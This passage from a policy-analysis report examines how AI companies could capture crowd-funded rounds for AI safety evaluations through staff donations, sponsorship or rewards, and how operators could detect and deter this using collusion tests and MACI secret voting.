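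The industry wanted to make the repeal look popular. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes the report's finding that the group hoped to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". The group planned to recruit real people through marketing firms. Nearly 80% of the campaign's comments were supposed to come from people who had given their personal details in return for offers such as discounted children's films. According to the passages of the report quoted by Common Dreams (2021), almost every firm made up the responses instead.

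BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes one chain of contractors. The group gave the work to a political consultancy, which passed it to a second company, which used a small advertising firm in California. The advertising firm claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to send comments, but none of them had. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database and most of the rest from a list used in an earlier FCC proceeding.

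The Attorney General found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and concealed the industry's role. She found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. In 2021, three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and in 2023 three more agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The broadband companies paid no penalty in these settlements.

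It is unclear whether the comments made any difference, since the FCC did not have to follow the majority. The other side's numbers were no more reliable, because a single 19-year-old had submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Faking support for a QF project is harder, because each fake donor has to give money and pass any checks the operator uses. But the effect is more certain, because the formula automatically gives a project more money for each additional donor.

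The main lesson of the case is that blame can be hard to assign. A lab could pay a firm for each donor the firm recruited and never learn that the donors were fake. An operator that caught the fakes could remove them but might never be able to show that the lab was responsible. Farrell and Schneier argue in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the fraud because it was relatively crude, and that AI can produce convincing comments on the same scale.

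### Four hundred employees with $25 each

A lab could capture funding without fake accounts by relying on donations from its staff. Suppose a round has a $100,000 matching pool and two projects. One is a demanding test of whether AI models help people plan attacks, and 200 people with no connection to any lab give it $10 each. The other is an easy test that the lab expects to pass, and 400 of the lab's employees give it $25 each.

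The outsiders' raw match is (200 × √10)² − $2,000 = $398,000, and the employees' is (400 × √25)² − $10,000 = $3,990,000. After the operator scales these down to fit the pool, the mild test gets $90,930 and the demanding test gets $9,070. By giving $10,000, the employees have directed about $91,000 of the sponsor's money, whereas the lab would have received no match if it had given the same amount in its own name.

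Here is how the result changes with the number of employees, their choices and the way the operator counts them:

| Who gives to what | Demanding test's match | Mild test's match |
|---|---|---|
| 200 outsiders to the demanding test, no employees | $100,000 | $0 |
| The same outsiders, and 127 employees to the mild test | $49,872 | $50,128 |
| The same outsiders, and 400 employees to the mild test | $9,070 | $90,930 |
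| As above, but 100 of the 400 employees choose the demanding test | $36,301 | $63,699 |
| 400 employees to the mild test, counted as one donor | $100,000 | $0 |

Only 127 employees, giving a total of $3,175, could take half the pool. The number of donors matters more than the size of each gift. If all 400 employees gave $10 each, like the other donors, the mild test would still get about $80,000.

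Identity checks would not remove any of these donors, because each is a real person with one account. CO-QF, which discounts donors who act alike, would cut their match to zero if they gave to nothing else. But in a larger round, the lab could advise its staff to support a few other projects too. If they chose different projects from one another, some of the match would return.

The operator could instead treat each employer as a single donor by adding up its employees' gifts to a project before taking the square root. The 400 employees then count as one donor who gave $10,000, and a lone donor gets no match. If 20 outsiders also gave the mild test $10 each, the combined donor would still form pairs with them, raising the test's match from about $950 to about $4,000, a small share of the pool.

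This rule fails to distinguish employees who followed instructions from those who made up their own minds. It would count the 100 dissenters in the fourth row as one donor. It would do the same to 400 nurses from one hospital group who each gave $25 to a test of medical advice, and if they were the test's only donors, the test would get no match. An operator could apply the rule only to labs, but it would then discount some of the donors who know most about how AI models fail.

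The rule also depends on knowing where people work. Contractors, investors, customers and fans of the lab would fall outside it.

A lab could share the cost openly by matching its employees' donations. Anthropic adds up to three dollars to each dollar its employees give to charity, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At that rate, if each of the 400 staff gave $6.25, the company would bring each gift up to $25. If the operator credited the whole $25 to each employee, the staff would direct $91,000 at a combined personal cost of $2,500. If it counted the company's $7,500 as a separate donation from one donor, the mild test would get about $74,600. Nothing suggests that anyone has used the scheme this way, or that it would cover gifts to a QF round.

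### Do employees follow their employer?

The best evidence on whether employers influence their employees' donations comes from American election campaigns, where donors have to name their employers. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2020) found in *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* that candidates supported by a company's chief executive received three times as much money from its employees as other candidates did. The pattern also held when the chief executive changed, including after a retirement or death, which suggests that the boss has some influence and that shared politics within an industry doesn't fully explain the donations.

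An earlier summary of the research, *Do CEOs Affect Employee Political Choices?* (Babenko 2016), reports that executives' influence on employees' political choices was more than five times as large in companies that had declared spending on open support for candidates. Executives in heavily regulated industries also had more influence, and employees were more likely to back the boss's candidate if the candidate sat on a committee overseeing the company. If the same holds for labs, the influence would be strongest where the lab has most at stake.

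Another study is less worrying. *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (2021) compared donations by employees of 12,737 US public companies with donations by the companies' political action committees, which give money to candidates. Only 16.7% of the employees' money went to candidates their employer's committee also supported. When a committee abruptly switched its money from one party to the other, employees' giving changed only modestly.

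The two studies are compatible. Most employees' donations have nothing to do with the company, but a boss can still shift some of them. That may be enough in a small funding round, since 127 people could take half the pool in the example. Also, choosing an AI evaluation doesn't involve party loyalties that might outweigh an employer's wishes, so employees could be easier to persuade than in elections.

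Some employers also pressure their employees outright. Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics* reports that one in four American employees in a national survey said their boss had contacted them about politics. Most of that contact was probably harmless, and the summary describes the employees under inappropriate pressure as a small but significant minority.

A lab might not need to ask its employees to steer funding in its favor. Many of Anthropic's employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to Pollard. They can't sell or give away most of them until spring 2027, so until then they have a personal reason to prefer good news about the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, apparently because many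 staff expected the company to become more valuable.

### Rewards for donors and evaluators

Labs can also offer donors something that costs the lab little. If a lab gave 400 donors $50 each in model credit, the credit would have a list price of $20,000 but would probably cost the lab much less to provide. Early access to a new model could cost almost nothing.

An operator can ban such rewards, as Gitcoin did when a project explicitly promised them, but it is hard to decide which rewards to ban. Gitcoin had once allowed the project Commons Stack to offer a non-transferable reward called a trusted seed. Gitcoin reasoned that only a fixed group of existing followers could receive the reward, so the project wasn't using it to attract new ones. A lab could make the same argument about credits for existing customers.

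Rewarding evaluators is subtler because it influences the proposals before donors see them. Suppose a lab gives two friendly evaluators early access to its models and refuses a third. The first two can promise results on the day a model comes out, while the third can only promise to test it months later. Donors may reasonably prefer the faster proposals. The lab has then influenced the round without asking anyone to donate, and neither an identity check nor a matching formula can detect that influence.

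The prospect of a job works in a similar way, since an evaluator who hopes to join a lab may propose a test that is less awkward for the lab without anyone suggesting it. It would help donors judge proposals if evaluators disclosed their access agreements and job talks, though disclosure can't reveal a private hope. Current arrangements show that evaluators depend on labs for access, but there is no documented case of this changing what an evaluator proposed to a crowd.

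### Paying for the pool

Sponsoring the whole round would cost a lab more than organising its employees, but it could have a much greater effect. In the example, a lab could provide the $100,000 on condition that every evaluator had the developers' written consent. The lab could then keep out the demanding test by refusing permission, which would leave outsiders with only the mild one to vote for, even though the condition sounds like a reasonable legal precaution.

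Labs can easily afford to sponsor a round. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a giving fund that the company wholly owns, subject to shareholders' approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the company's listing value. Anthropic says that it won't use them for lobbying or political giving, and it hasn't announced any plan to sponsor a crowd-funded round of evaluations. A more modest condition could also be effective, such as a promise to renew the sponsorship if the first round goes well.

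The nearest precedent is Gitcoin's 2023 agreement with the oil company Shell. Gitcoin announced that Shell would contribute to the matching pools of its next four climate rounds and take part in a programming competition about energy. Many projects in those rounds existed to fight climate change, and some of their founders were furious.

In *A comment on the Shell X Gitcoin Partnership*, kyle, a Gitcoin leader, replied that Gitcoin had been right to take the money but might not have been right to promote Shell as a partner without consulting the community. Projects could choose on their application form whether to accept Shell's money. GainForest, a team that had worked on climate policy, refused it and argued that even a small contribution gave Shell unearned legitimacy. One person ticked the box by accident while helping a friend apply. A youth climate group from Lebanon, which had raised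 $15 so far, disliked the arrangement but stayed in.

In *Climate Program & Shell*, Gitcoin apologised for its poor communication, kept the money optional for projects and promised to disclose it. It also moved the climate round to separate management. There is no evidence that Shell chose any projects or changed the rules of entry, so this wasn't capture in the sense used here. It does show how readily an operator short of money will accept a sponsor with a stake in the subject. Projects that opt out also have less matching money to compete for, and a sponsor's critics are the most likely to opt out.

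There is some evidence that those who run or pay for part of a programme can change which projects get in. In round 14, organisers of Gitcoin's side rounds, which served particular communities or causes, could overrule its fraud team. Because the software linked the side rounds to the main one, projects got into the main round without meeting its criteria. Gitcoin treated this as a technical fault to fix. The organisers let extra projects in, whereas a lab would be more interested in keeping some out.

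### Influence over the operator

A round operator can move as much money with one decision as 400 employees can by donating. In the example, $91,000 depends on whether the operator counts everyone at the same employer as one donor. The operator also decides which proposals are technically sound, how strict the identity checks are and which suspicious accounts to remove. A lab might influence these decisions through a consulting contract, free credits or a contribution to the operator's running costs, any of which could cost less than the pool.

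Weak defences can also result from an ordinary budget decision. Gitcoin's elected representatives saved $10,000 to $15,000 by cutting human reviews before round 14. Gitcoin's fraud team complained that the cut had no scientific basis and made 4,833 flags less certain. Nobody has suggested that an interested party was behind the cut, but a sponsor that wanted weaker checks could get them by declining to pay for reviewers, which would look like an attempt to save money.

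There seems to be no recorded case of anyone buying a QF operator's decisions, but conflicts of interest are fairly common. For example, Human Passport competed for matching money in a round whose donors it was screening, and Arena sells evaluations to the labs it ranks. Fixing the formula and entry rules before donations open would remove some of the operator's discretion, but not all of it, because someone still has to judge whether a proposed test is good.

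### Why labs might fail, or not try

Many lab employees might choose the demanding test. Some work on safety and want to know what their models can do before attackers find out. In the example, if 137 of the 400 backed the demanding test, the two projects would split the pool about equally. The election evidence suggests that most employees won't simply copy their employer. A lab doesn't always prefer a mild test either, since doing well on a demanding one is better publicity, and a dangerous flaw can do the lab far more harm if it goes unnoticed.

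A campaign would also be hard to keep secret. If each of 400 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be less than a 2% chance that nobody did. If the donations were made on a public blockchain, anyone could see 400 identical gifts to one project, although not where the donors worked. The scandal could easily do more damage to the lab than the test it was trying to stop would have. The risk of exposure is a much weaker deterrent to a campaign that breaks no rules. A lab could openly encourage its staff to support "responsible evaluation", mention a few projects by name and deny any wrongdoing.

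Funding evaluations through foundations instead of a crowd has its own weaknesses. A lab could influence a foundation by winning over a handful of people, and no public list of donations would show it. The ties that Bak-Coleman mapped between AI investors and evaluators run through charities of this kind. It is easier to add many donors to a crowdfunding round, but their donations leave more evidence. Foundation staff, however, have more time than individual donors to read a proposal and notice that a test is too easy.

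Depriving a test of crowd funding stops it only if nobody else will pay for it. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Evaluators who lost out in a $100,000 round might then find the money elsewhere fairly easily, but much of it would come from people whose fortunes depend on the companies being tested.

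## How could capture be detected?

A round operator that suspects capture has to find out whether the donors are distinct people, whether they coordinated, and whether the result favoured an interested party. Identity checks help only with the first question. To look for coordination, the operator needs to know what donors gave, when, and where the money came from. To judge whether a lab benefited, the operator needs to know who works for the lab, which proposals lost, and what the funded tests found.

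The answers can conflict. In the earlier example, 400 real lab employees steer $90,930 to the mild test whether they are following their boss's request or each think that test is more useful.

The evidence on how well such methods work comes from Gitcoin, academic peer review and clinical trials.

### Did the donors coordinate?

One sign of collusion is that many donors chose the same projects. Suppose a round has 20 projects and every donor picks five. Two donors choosing at random would make the same selection once in 15,504 times, so 30 people with identical selections were almost certainly influenced by the same thing, which could be an organiser or just a newsletter. Gitcoin let people donate to a ready-made list of projects, called a collection, and Jiajia and colleagues warned that discounting overlapping donations could penalise donors who used one.

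The opposite pattern, a group of donors with few links to the rest of the round, can also look suspicious. Bernardineli, Zargham and Emmett (2022), in *Colluding Communities or New Markets?*, mapped the links between donors and projects in Gitcoin's round 8. The 966 donors in the group around a project called DAppChaser had few connections elsewhere. The group could have been fraudulent, or made up of newcomers from places such as China, whom Gitcoin was trying to attract. The researchers used two communities they knew first-hand as their examples of normal ones, so the comparison was not neutral.

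Overlap methods face a harder test in peer review. At computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and some have secretly agreed to bid for one another's. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) planted rings of colluders in two sets of bids, one with 596 reviewers and the other with 2,483. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best existing detection method overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. If the method flagged ten people, about five would be innocent. The methods used only bids and authorship, though, and a funding round would also have dates and payment records.

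The dates of donations are only limited evidence of collusion. *Gitcoin Grants Research*, a set of working notes, describes projects whose donors mostly give on the same day or two, often in identical amounts. It calls this "Grants Marketing" and warns that it does not prove collusion. In *Investigate the Emergence of Subgraphs over time*, Minnee planned to look for donors who give early to influence others, wait until the end or form alliances, but no results seem to be public. An operator could compare a lab's employees with other donors to the same project. If most of the employees gave within a few hours while everyone else's donations were spread over two weeks, something probably prompted them, but a colleague's chat message would produce the same pattern as an instruction from management.

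A shared source of money is stronger evidence of fake accounts than of an employer rewarding its staff for donating. Gitcoin's *Sybil-scorer*, a free software library, checks whether one wallet supplied the money for several others and whether their transactions look alike. But a lab already pays all its employees, so a shared source is expected. A bank record can't show whether a $50 bonus was a reward for donating, although an expense claim or an email might.

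A careful organiser could avoid most of these signs by asking staff to vary their amounts, give on different days and support other projects too. Attackers were already doing some of this in Gitcoin's round 9. Gitcoin's *Wenjia Ha Data Analysis of Contributions for Round 9* found that half of the suspicious donors' gifts went to a legitimate project, apparently as cover. *Gitcoin Hacking Sessions Agenda* (Bernardineli, 2021) also recorded attackers who mixed suspicious and legitimate projects. The round 9 analysis argues that cover gifts and transaction fees should cost an attacker more than the extra match is worth. But if each of the 400 employees gave another $5 to unrelated projects, the cover would cost $2,000 and protect nearly $91,000.

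### The optimality gap

BlockScience, a research firm that studied Gitcoin's rounds, tried to detect successful collusion without having to recognise the tactics. It reasoned that colluders would arrange their gifts to draw as much match as possible, while ordinary donors would not. *Investigate the Optimality Gap as an Indicator of Collusion on Gitcoin Grants* (2021) sets out the calculation for a single project:

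1. Take the project, its donors, the other projects they support and those projects' donors.
2. Add up the matches of all the projects in this neighbourhood. Call the total M.
3. Rearrange who gives to which project, keeping the same numbers of donors, projects and gifts, until the total match is as large as possible. Call this total M*.
4. Calculate the optimality gap, which is 1 − M/M*.

Suppose 19 donors make 20 gifts of $10, ten to each of two projects, with one donor supporting both. The raw matches add up to $1,800. If all 19 had backed one project and one of them had also backed the other, the total would have been $3,420. The gap is 1 − 1,800/3,420, or 47%. A gap near zero means the gifts drew nearly as much matching money as any arrangement of them could have.

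BlockScience expected the gaps to form two clusters, a large one of ordinary projects with wide gaps and a smaller one of possible colluders with narrow gaps. People would then review the projects with narrow gaps. The researchers never managed to check whether the clusters exist. Finding the best arrangement means recalculating the match repeatedly, and a large-scale analysis might need tens of thousands of calculations. *2nd research iteration results & roadmapping* (Bernardineli, 2021) reported that the team could compute the gap only in limited cases and needed more research before testing the hypothesis. The team had tried simulated attacks only on small parts of Gitcoin's data.

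Jiajia and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the method "can detect most efficient collusion schemes". They gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Gitcoin's *Token Engineering Open Science Program* (2022) describes an eight-week project that looked at this trade-off, among other questions. It calls the insights actionable but gives no figures either.

The 400-employee example shows another problem, which faster computers wouldn't fix. None of those employees gives to a second project, so the mild test's neighbourhood contains one project and 400 gifts. Nobody can rearrange those gifts, so the gap is zero. The demanding test's gap is zero for the same reason, but it would also be zero for any honest project whose supporters are all newcomers. The lab could widen its own gap by having its staff support other projects. The measure might then flag the newcomers' project and miss the lab's.

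### Recomputing the match without one employer

A more practical test is to leave out everyone who works for one employer, recompute the match and report how much money moves. The arithmetic is the same as for Gitcoin's fraud tax, with an employer's staff in place of the flagged accounts. Here is the test applied to the 400 employees and 200 outsiders:

| Donors left out | Demanding test's match | Mild test's match | Money that moves |
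|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $9,070 | $90,930 | None |
| All 400 employees | $100,000 | $0 | $90,930 |
| 400 donors picked at random | About $9,200 | About $90,800 | Usually under $5,000 |
| All 200 outsiders | $0 | $100,000 | $9,070 |
| 200 of the 400 employees | $28,571 | $71,429 | $19,501 |

The comparison with random donors matters because leaving out a large group could change the result even if its members had nothing in common. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, developed this kind of test for conferences. They remove a suspected group's reviews, count how many of its own papers lose their places, and repeat the exercise with 200 random groups of the same size. They then calculate

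p = (1 + number of random groups with at least as large an effect)/(1 + number of random groups)

and flag the suspected group if p is below 1%. Two further measures look for unfairly low scores given to rivals and for unusual disagreement between reviewers.

In simulations based on a conference with 2,594 papers, the count of lost places became reliable once a ring had about 50 members, and all three measures together became reliable at about 20. The collusion was artificial, and because the conference had hidden its reviewers' identities, the researchers assigned reviews to stand-in reviewers at random.

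They also say the 1% limit protects innocent collaborators. It may not protect innocent colleagues, because people who share a profession and talk to each other are poorly compared with a random group. An honest employer's staff could easily move more money than 400 strangers would. Other employers with a similar number of donors would be a fairer comparison, if the round has any.

Testing more employers produces more false alarms. With 50 employers and a 1% chance of error for each, there is about a 40% chance of flagging at least one by luck. The usual remedy is to divide the 1% by 50, which gives a limit of 0.02% for each employer. With 200 random groups, p cannot fall below about 0.5%, so the operator would need at least 5,000 groups to reach that limit.

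There is no established threshold for when a shift should prompt a review. A sensible starting point would be to review any shift that reaches 5% of the pool or decides whether a project gets enough money to go ahead. In Gitcoin's rounds 9 to 11, the suspected fake accounts together moved between 0.6% and 6.6% of the pool, so 5% from a single employer would be a lot. In the example, 30 employees giving $25 each would move $5,182, enough to reach the 5% threshold, and all 400 employees together move 18 times the threshold.

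The review could start by asking the lab, and then some donors, whether the lab had contacted staff about the round. A large shift isn't evidence of wrongdoing in itself. The 200 outsiders would also trigger a review if they all worked for one university, because leaving them out moves $9,070.

The last row of the table shows how a lab could get around the test. If half of its 400 donors hid where they worked, the operator would leave out only the other half and see a shift of $19,501, about a fifth of the true figure, because the hidden half would be enough to keep most of the pool. If two labs each supplied 200 of the donors, leaving out either lab would also move only $19,501, so the operator should also try leaving out all the labs at once. That would still miss a campaign that relied on contractors, relatives and customers.

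### Did the result favour the lab?

Before donations open, an operator could ask independent experts to rate how bad each proposed test's results might look for each lab. It could then check whether a lab's employees preferred milder tests than other donors did, and whether the funded tests were milder than the refused ones. The refused tests should include those the operator turned away, because a lab with influence over the operator might have blocked tougher tests before donors saw them.

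A round's results could also be compared with a forecast. In early 2025 Gitcoin held a contest to predict how one of its rounds would divide $1.5 million. The *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best of 11 models had an error score of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing, and suggests that such forecasts might help to detect anomalies. However, a surprising result could also mean that donors had information the model lacked. And if a lab had influenced every earlier round, the forecasts of a model trained on those rounds would already reflect that influence, so it wouldn't show up as an anomaly.

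If a lab's donors had supported friendly evaluators, those evaluators might later report milder findings about the lab than others did. Medicine has decades of data on a similar question. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that company-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to favour the sponsor's product.

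| What was favourable to the product | Ratio | 95% interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | Moderate |
| Results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | Low |

If half of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the company-sponsored ones did. The figure for harms, the closest parallel to a test for dangerous behaviour, is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

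The cause of the gap is much harder to show. Cochrane found the sponsored studies no worse on most standard checks, such as randomisation and follow-up, and better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). Cochrane still concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, and University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) quotes the senior author, Lisa Bero, calling the evidence "definitive". That seems too strong, because companies may pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, which would produce a gap even if every trial were fair.

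Sponsors may also influence how researchers frame the question or design the study, as the university's article suggests, and the standard checks could miss this. Cochrane found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. This is difficult to explain by a good choice of products and looks more like favourable interpretation.

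A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded entirely by industry and in 80% of 106 with mixed funding. All these trials had some industry money, so the figures can't show what fully independent trials would have found.

AI evaluations would have the same ambiguity, because a lab's employees may support tests in areas where they know their lab's model is good. An independent team could repeat some of the tests to check whether the evaluators had reported them fairly, but that wouldn't reveal whether donors had passed over a more demanding test.

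Sample size is another obstacle. If half of ordinary evaluations were favourable to a lab, an analyst would need about 210 evaluations with support from its donors and 210 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Cochrane's ratio of 1.27. By comparison, Giveth's two rounds in October 2025 funded 64 projects in total. A lab could also make capture harder to detect by supporting a few demanding tests that it expected to pass. The comparison would also miss any tests that evaluators were too nervous to propose.

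### Why a good test still accuses honest people

Suppose a round has 2,000 donors, and a test for collusion catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of honest donors. The table shows how the results depend on the number of colluders.

| Colluders in the round | Colluders flagged | Honest donors flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 80 | 18% |
| 40 | 36 | 98 | 73% |
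| 10 | 9 | About 100 | 92% |

With 40 colluders, the test classifies 95% of donors correctly, but almost three-quarters of the people it flags are innocent. Gitcoin's classifier wrongly flagged thousands of real donors in round 14, when about 22% of donors were fake. Organised lab employees could be a much smaller share of donors.

Flagging only donors who fail two tests would reduce the number of honest donors flagged if the tests' errors were unrelated. In the 40-colluder case, two tests of the same quality would then flag about 32 colluders and five honest donors. But overlap and timing tests tend to flag the same honest donors, because 50 people who read the same newsletter may choose the same projects on the same day.

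After round 9, Gitcoin (2022) argued for flagging aggressively and having people review the flags leniently. Its example was someone who donates less than a dollar to each of ten projects that might issue tokens. This could be a bot, or a poor person who likes those projects and whose voice QF is supposed to amplify. The approach is reasonable as long as the operator has enough reviewers and keeps the flagged names private. Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation can damage a peer reviewer's reputation, and a donor who worked for a lab could face the same risk.

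Capture is even harder to detect in small rounds, because donors from the same employer can favor the same test by chance. Suppose ten donors work for a lab and seven of them back a test that 40% of the other donors support. If each of the ten had chosen independently with the same 40% chance of backing it, at least seven would have done so 5.5% of the time. In a round with 20 employers of that size, about one would show this much support by chance. If the lab had 100 donors and 70 backed the test, the probability of at least that much support by chance would be less than one in a million.

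The peer-review simulations show the same difficulty. In a dataset of 136 reviewers, Rabinovitz and colleagues' combined measures consistently caught most collusion strategies only once the ring had about 25 members, nearly a fifth of the total. They also expect detection to fail when a ring reaches half of the reviewers, because the colluders then determine what looks normal. A lab could easily supply half the donors in a funding round with a few hundred participants.

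The operator can at least calculate exactly how much money moves when it leaves out an employer, whatever the size of the round. It can also combine evidence from several rounds. Two project owners in the kind of reciprocal deal Pasquini described could take turns supporting each other's projects, so that neither seemed to be returning a favour in any single round. Comparing rounds would reveal the pattern, but only after the operator had paid out the earlier pools.

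### What would a round have to record?

Most of these tests need information that Gitcoin's rounds never asked for. Each record also has a cost.

| Record | What it helps to test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' employers, including recent and contract work | How much money moves without one employer | Can expose staff who back tests their employer dislikes |
| Donors' shares and options in AI companies | Whether investors acted like a lab's staff | Reveals personal wealth |
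| Rewards, refunds and employer matching for donations | Whether someone paid for the gifts | Asks employees to report on their employer |
| Evaluators' grants, free credits, access agreements and job talks | Whether evaluators with ties to a lab report milder findings | May conflict with confidentiality agreements or reveal career plans |
| Every proposal, with the reasons for any rejection | Whether funded tests are milder than refused ones | May reveal test methods or embarrass applicants |

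The last two are the easiest to publish, once live test questions are removed. Gitcoin's *Experimental Sybil Identification Method using Graph Deep Learning* (2023) is a partial precedent, a page that shows a grant application with its reviews and the decision. That application succeeded, and people whose proposals fail may be less happy to see the reasons online. Bak-Coleman mapped evaluators' ties to AI companies largely from their own websites and public grant records, which suggests that outsiders would use such disclosures. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff with a potential conflict write down how they contributed to an assessment. Evaluators in a funding round could publish the same information with their results.

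Publishing donors' records is more dangerous. If a round listed each donor's employer and gifts, a lab could check which of its staff had followed its instructions, which would help it enforce the collusion the list was meant to expose. Publishing only totals for each employer is safer but can still reveal where individuals gave. If three of a lab's employees took part and the total showed that all their money went to a demanding test, the lab would know that each of them had funded it. On a public blockchain, linking a wallet to an employer could also help identify the wallet's owner and expose their other transactions.

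The operator could instead keep donors' records private, let an outside auditor rerun the calculations, and publish totals only for employers with, say, 20 or more donors. The auditor would still depend on what donors chose to disclose, because a work email address can confirm that someone works at a lab, but no similar check can rule out a connection to one.

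## Which rules would make capture harder?

A round operator can't rely on finding capture after people have donated, so the rules need to make capture harder beforehand. Secret voting makes paid donors less reliable to whoever pays them, and limits on employers weaken organised donations by staff. Neither rule affects a lab that sponsors the pool or does favours for evaluators, so those cases need different rules.

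### How secret voting works

The best-known system is Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Buterin proposed in a forum post, *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. In a funding round, a vote is a donor's instruction about which projects should get their money. The process has five steps:

1. The organisers check that each donor is a distinct person and put the donor's public key on a list. The donor keeps the matching private key and signs messages with it.
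2. The donor signs a vote, encrypts it so that only a coordinator can read it, and posts it on a public blockchain.
3. Until the round closes, the donor can send more encrypted messages to replace the vote or switch to a new key. After a switch, messages signed with the old key have no effect.
4. When the round closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages, discards the invalid ones and calculates the result.
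5. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the count is right without seeing the votes.

Suppose a lab pays people $50 each to back the mild test from the earlier example. A donor can secretly switch keys, vote for the mild test with the old key and show the lab the voting message. The coordinator discards that vote, and the donor backs the demanding test with the new key. The lab can confirm that the message is on the blockchain and contains the promised vote, but it can't tell whether the vote counted.

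The lab could ask for the donor's private key instead. But the donor might already have replaced it, and under Buterin's design anyone who holds the key can take the donor's deposit, so donors have a reason not to share it.

Because the totals are public, the lab could also promise all 400 employees a bonus if the mild test does well. But if one employee secretly switched to the demanding test, the mild test's match would fall by only $173, so each employee could vote freely and still expect the bonus. Employees who agree with their boss or want to be loyal would still do as the boss asked.

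Some loopholes remain. One commenter on Buterin's post noted that whoever posts the first message can prove that no key switch came before it. Another replied that the voting software could switch everyone's key as soon as the round opens. In the post, Buterin concedes that a voter could still sell a key to a buyer who keeps it inside tamper-proof hardware.

### Who watches the coordinator?

The coordinator sees every vote, so a dishonest coordinator could tell a lab which donors had obeyed. But that coordinator couldn't block a vote or produce a false tally, according to *Welcome to MACI* by PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team that maintains the software.

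Two proposals would hide voters from the coordinator as well. In *Adding anonymization to MACI*, a voter cancels a key and then proves they held one of the cancelled keys, without revealing which one. DoraHacks' *light weight maci anonymization* (2022) describes a simpler version that works as long as voters don't reveal their identities to the coordinator. In a screened round, someone has to know who the donors are, so the organisation that checks identities would have to be separate from the coordinator.

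MACI also needs reliable identity checks to begin with. A person with 100 fake accounts doesn't need proof of how they voted.

### Has it stopped bribery?

MACI works as software, but there is little evidence about how much bribery it prevents. The QF system clr.fund has the longest record. It launched in June 2020 and has distributed more than $2 million, according to Gitcoin's *clr.fund*. An early description, *Trust-minimized quadratic matching (clr.fund)*, gives a limit of 16 projects per round, though its developers had successfully tested 1,024. PSE's *2024 q2 review* (2024) reports that people at the ETHDam hackathon used clr.fund in April 2024 to divide $10,000 between projects. Neither clr.fund nor DoraHacks seems to have published a measurement of bribery with and without secret votes.

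The closest thing to a test comes from Zuzalu, a community that organises temporary gatherings, which held public QF rounds in early 2024 and MACI rounds a few months later. In *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu’s Second Set of QF Rounds*, Joel Miller compared similar groups of voters in both sets of rounds for signs of coordination. He expected bribed donors to give similar amounts, so he measured how much donations varied each day. In the technology round, the average variation rose from 1.25 to 1.73 under MACI, but the change was not statistically significant. In the events rounds, it fell from 1.87 to 1.79 in one case and to 1.48 in the other.

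He also compared which projects each pair of voters supported. Voters in the technology round were about as similar as before, but one of the events rounds had many more pairs who voted almost identically. That could be innocent, since people may support only the event nearest to them. Participants made far fewer accusations of kickbacks during and after the MACI rounds, but the community had also become clearer about what it considered acceptable.

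Miller describes a cheap way around MACI. A project owner pays people to film themselves voting in the last half hour. The voters could still change their votes afterwards, but most might not bother.

Gitcoin used MACI again in its October 2025 round for privacy software, in which donors cast 7,427 votes on 93 projects. Gitcoin later wrote that MACI had prevented vote-buying, but gave no evidence. The organisers had not been worried about coercion. They were more concerned that large communities could mobilise their members, and didn't know whether any had done so.

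### Secrecy also hides the evidence

MACI keeps votes secret so that a briber can't check them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking for capture. Miller invited readers to suggest tests for collusion in the Zuzalu data but couldn't publish the votes. Secrecy also deprives people falsely accused of cheating of evidence they could use to defend themselves. Fileverse, for example, defended itself by showing that accounts like its suspicious donors had also backed other projects. Under MACI, it couldn't have seen those donations.

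The coordinator could run some tests privately. If the donor list recorded employers, the coordinator could recompute the match without each lab's staff and publish only how much money moved. In principle, it could add a zero-knowledge proof that it had done the calculation correctly. But the coordinator would then know which employees had gone against their employer. The anonymous versions of MACI would also break the link between votes and employers unless each new key carried an employer label.

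Secret voting makes most sense where the main danger is bribery or pressure from a boss. If the main danger is fake accounts, public donations are more useful because many more people can look for the fake accounts.

### Limits on donors with a stake

An operator can also limit interested donors directly. The table applies three rules to the earlier round, in which 200 outsiders back a demanding test, 400 lab employees back a mild one, and $100,000 is at stake.

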